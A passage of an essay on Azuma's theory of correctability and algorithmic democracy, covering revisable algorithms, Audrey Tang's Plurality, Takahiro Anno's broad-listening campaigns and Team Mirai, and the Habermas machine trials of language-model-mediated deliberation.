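The largest change is in what he expects of technology. In 2013 he thought that only people's attitudes prevented assemblies from showing citizens' comments during debates. In later posts, which nishio reproduces in *technology makes ambiguity of democracy*, he wrote that technology cannot improve democracy and can only make its ambiguity visible, which he thought was fine. Now that he came to think of it, he added, this was what he had wanted to say in *Philosophy of Correctability*. (He seems to have found this out after the event, much as the grandfather found out the rule about the shop.)

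## Does the argument hold when algorithms can be revised?

Azuma's argument depends on algorithms treating the meaning of a people's principles as fixed, and the obvious reply is that they don't have to. Engineers retrain models all the time and rewrite objective functions when the results look bad. The Japanese Supreme Court took 23 years to change its mind about Article 14, so software looks, if anything, easier to correct.

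### Better estimates and better targets

This reply is partly right, as the history of American kidney transplants shows. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, recount that in the early 2000s the allocation system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably give them. Suppose it added the two numbers. A 30-year-old who had waited 2 years and would gain 20 years would score 22, while a 65-year-old who had waited 6 years and would gain 8 years would score 14. Better medical data might raise the older patient's expected gain from 8 years to 9. But survival data cannot show that it is unfair to count remaining years, when a 65-year-old is bound to have fewer of them.

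People made that objection, among others. After many rounds of public consultation, the authorities adopted a new algorithm that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. So people can correct an algorithm's target, and Azuma would be wrong to deny it. But the correction took 20 years, a long time for patients who need a kidney. It also came from people arguing about fairness, and the old system would never have produced it by updating its estimates.

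Revision can be much faster. In her March 2026 dialogue with Azuma, Audrey Tang described how Taiwan distributed face masks in 2020. The government had published the system's code, and its designers thought the distribution was fair because everyone lived equally far from a supply of masks. The opposition checked this against map data. Travelling ten kilometres takes ten minutes by metro in a city but can mean a three-hour wait for a bus in the countryside, so a villager could need at least 18 times as long as a city resident to cover the same distance. More precise distance data would only have helped the designers make the distances more equal. The opposition designed another method and raised it in parliament, and the government adopted it within three days.

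This is Tang's own account of a government she served in, and she has every reason to present it favorably. Still, it is a clear case of a correction in Azuma's sense, because the designers had misunderstood what equal access meant, while nobody's wishes had changed. It was also an easy case, since both parties wanted everyone to get masks and could settle their dispute by checking a bus timetable. Whether Japan should amend Article 9 can't be settled by checking a fact of that kind.

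An algorithm could quite possibly have made the correction itself. A good language model that read the villagers' complaints could well suggest counting minutes, and a better one might have found the 1973 reading of Article 14 in 1950. Azuma's argument does not depend on AI being weak, so better models do not by themselves refute it. If a model suggests a new target and people accept it, the model has played the same role as the Taiwanese opposition. If it imposes the target without asking anyone, then however good the new principle is, people have to live by one they never accepted.

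For the same reason, the argument does not show that algorithms would govern badly. Someone who cares more about getting a mask than about having a say in how the state distributes masks can accept everything Azuma says about correction and still prefer Narita's proposal.

Tang proposes that systems stop maximising. Once a system pushes some number as high as possible, she said, it treats anyone who can't help raise that number as noise and eventually filters them out. She would look for approaches that are "good enough" where people have to decide together, and leave room for disagreement everywhere else. In the town that could afford either longer nursery hours or more buses, the algorithm chose the nursery by 3.4 points to 3.2. If the town instead accepts any plan that scores at least 3, both plans pass, and the residents can argue about which they want and whether 3 is the right threshold.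 The software still rules out bad plans, but a tiny difference in weights no longer decides between the acceptable ones.

### Who gets to correct the past

A theory of correctability also has to account for people in power who "correct" the past to suit themselves. A correction should leave people free to object to it, and Tang's standard requires more. In the programme she and the economist Glen Weyl call Plurality, which promotes technology for cooperating across differences, a process must be inspectable, contestable and revisable. She suggested to Azuma that this was what he meant by correctability.

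Being able to inspect the earlier version helps distinguish a correction from a falsification. The judges of 1973 left the 1950 judgment in the law reports, where anyone can compare the two. The usual tools for shared code also keep every earlier version and record who changed what. A ministry that deletes a massacre from a textbook, by contrast, hopes that pupils will never see the old edition. The grandfather with the shop does rather badly by this test. His new rule is better, but he says it was always the rule, when a correction should admit the earlier error.

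A government can also do terrible things openly, so inspection is not enough unless courts, opposition parties and a free press can contest what it does.

Narita's scheme is especially hard to inspect. Observers can watch a ballot count, which is much cruder, but Narita's algorithm uses data that includes what people search for and buy, which no decent government would publish. The government could publish the weights the algorithm derived, but outsiders could not check them without the data. Auditors with privileged access might be able to, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

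### A goal for the engineers

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction novelist, has tried to put some of Azuma's ideas into practice. He ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without an established party's backing and came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes. According to a Genron announcement reproduced by Nishio, both "General Will 2.0" and "Philosophy of Correctability" influenced his campaign strategy.

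The campaign relied on broad listening, which means using software, now often language models, to collect and summarise the opinions of very many people. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, describe an AI avatar, trained on Anno's manifesto, that answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. Anno also put the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code, and accepted 87 changes. One user asked for public funding of the RSV vaccine for pregnant women, and the proposal was in the manifesto a day later.

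The engineer Daisuke Katsura remarked at the time that the screen Azuma once wanted to hang in parliament was broad listening. A year earlier, Nishio had similarly called Narita's scheme fully automated broad listening. The same tools can serve Azuma's politics or Narita's, depending on who makes the decisions after the software has collected people's opinions.

Anno's campaign used Talk to the City, a program that maps opinions as dots and puts similar ones close together. In *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, Nishio tells Anno that people who had looked at the dots had nowhere to meet and discuss them. They could see that others disagreed, but they could not easily persuade anyone or find out that they were wrong. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, hopes that participation platforms can express the general will once education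 has helped people to form it again. If Azuma is right that a people works out its will by correcting itself, some of that correction has to happen on the platforms too.

On 18 September 2024, Anno and Katsura joined Azuma at Genron's café for a seven-and-a-half-hour debate on whether democracy can "really" be updated. Azuma had told Anno on the day of the Tokyo vote that a serious politician should think about ideology as well as technology. In posts he wrote after the debate, which Nishio reproduces, Azuma gave a reason for thinking that technology cannot improve democracy. Engineers need a goal, and he suspected that "democracy" and "deliberation" are too vague to give them one. He added that more research would not help, because the concepts are inherently vague.

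The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. "Health" is vague too. Doctors disagree about whether grief is an illness and how much pain is normal at 80, yet vaccines plainly improve health. Similarly, a ramp at a polling station improves democracy on any sensible definition. Vagueness is a problem only where different definitions lead to different judgments about what counts as an improvement, and there an engineer has to replace the vague idea with something measurable. Azuma's argument would be stronger if he said that people will then keep arguing about whether the engineer measured the right thing.

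### The Habermas machine

A trial published a month after the debate is a good test of this. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write statements that a divided group would endorse. They called the system the Habermas machine and gave it the goal of maximising the group's approval, which is the kind of goal Azuma doubted anyone could set.

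About five people in Britain consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short paragraph. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the top one. The machine redrafts it, and they vote again.

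The simulated election favours compromises. Suppose two members want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and the fifth wants a trial in local elections first but would otherwise lower the age. The other four put the trial second. Under a rule that compares the statements in pairs, the trial beats lowering the age by three votes to two and beats keeping it at 18 by the same margin, so it wins although only one member put it first.

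To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In other groups, participants criticized the machine's first statement, and 64% to 68% of them preferred its revised version. The order of the statements does not fully explain this preference, because a machine that had not seen the criticisms did worse. Groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in all.

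The machine's lead over the human mediators is modest, and the mediators were hardly professionals. But it did help people agree, and it took seconds, while the mediators took minutes. If finding agreement is one purpose of deliberation, the technology improved deliberation.

Critics dispute whether consensus is part of deliberation. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Engineers found a measurable substitute for a vague idea and did well by that measure, but started an argument about whether it was the right substitute. Azuma's posts would lead one to expect roughly this outcome, though not that the machine would work.

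The designers also had to decide how to combine people's preferences, a question that approval ratings could not settle. In an earlier version, they tried rules ranging from counting everyone equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. The finished machine at first weighted majorities and minorities roughly by their size. After the round of criticism, it gave minorities more than their proportional share, which could be seen as either a bias or a courtesy to the losing side.

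The name is also odd, because the members never speak to one another. Each writes alone, and a calculation produces the common position. This is very close to the Rousseau whom Azuma imagined in 2011 and quite far from Habermas. The round of criticism brings the process nearer to correctability, because people can tell the machine that it got their views wrong.

All these figures describe people who agreed to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. Azuma's underground man would not have taken part. A machine that represents every participant fairly may still leave out its strongest critics, unless they can object somewhere else.

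*Habermolt* (2026) goes further in the direction Azuma fears by delegating deliberation to AI representatives. Its reason is that participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can take part. Delegating would save time, but in the 2024 trial some people changed their minds, and a representative cannot do that for them. If two programs reach an agreement on behalf of two neighbours who never read it, the neighbours still disagree.

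Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions and use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people get information, form groups and hold leaders to account. This is a sensible limit for now, because a bad summary does less harm when readers can ignore it and are still free to argue about what goal the model should have been given.

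### Merging takes power

Tang borrows her picture of correction from open-source programming, where anyone can "fork" a program by copying it and changing the copy. To "merge" a change is to put it back into the main version. She advised Anno to merge good ideas even when they come from his rivals, as Taiwan did with the masks. A student in the audience objected that anyone can fork but somebody has to decide what to merge, and may sacrifice some people's interests to others'. Tang replied that a ruling party that refuses good changes can lose office to an opposition that adopts them. She is right, but that remedy needs elections, which Narita would abolish.

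The student's point fits Anno's own party well. In 2025 he won a seat in the upper house with Team Mirai, which he had founded with people from the Tokyo campaign. Schneier and Sanders report that the party received about 9,700 suggestions for version 1.0 of its manifesto and accepted 348, with Anno making the decisions. A chatbot that turns conversations into proposals had written 98% of the suggestions but only 190 of the accepted ones. So the party accepted about 2% of the chatbot's suggestions and about four-fifths of the roughly 200 that came by other routes. Some of the suggestions from other routes may have been small technical edits, but the chatbot still made it far easier to submit a suggestion than to have one accepted.

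Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the people who use his tools are probably not typical, so he uses the tools to learn about views he would have missed and does not count the responses as votes. This is close to Azuma's finished model of 2011. Anno also noticed that the use of Join, the Taiwanese government's consultation platform, had shrunk after Tang left office, and he concluded that such tools have to run automatically and without a charismatic leader. This is reasonable, but automation cannot make a government willing to change course in three days.

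Azuma thinks that elections make this openness hard to keep up. He cited Carl Schmitt, the German legal theorist who held that politics consists in distinguishing friend from enemy. Parties win votes by being different from other parties, whereas Plurality tries to avoid dividing people into two sides. When someone asked Anno about the American attack on Iran, he said that he did not have enough information yet and that people should start thinking about it together. Critics attacked him for this answer, which Azuma found honest but not what people expect from a politician. Tang replied that a politician has to hold on to both views, much as physicists can measure the same phenomenon as particles or as waves. This does not resolve the difficulty, because a party leader still has to vote yes or no.

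Schmitt's view is too simple to describe what parties ordinarily do, though. In October 2026 three parties agreed on a plan to change how Japan elects its lower house. According to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026), Anno liked the part that would bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote. But he opposed the plan because it also cut 31 seats filled by proportional representation, which he said would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to get in. His party had an interest in this objection, but it is also a good argument from correctability, because new parties are one way objections reach a parliament.

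Team Mirai has grown into a party with at least a dozen members in the Diet, Japan's parliament. 日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* (2026) reports that the party has published its internal goals for the last three months of 2026. By 30 October it had met 4 of 77 targets and was on course for 44. Publishing the goals makes the party easier to inspect, but a voter who thinks a target is a mistake still has to persuade the party to change it.

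Progress in the Diet has been slower. In July 2026, Anno and members of six other parties proposed, among other things, allowing legislators to use computers and tablets in the plenary chamber. J-CAST ニュース reports that Anno cheered online in October when the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a proposal to allow tablets in the chamber. In his 2013 lecture, Azuma said it would be easy to show the public's comments on a screen during debates.
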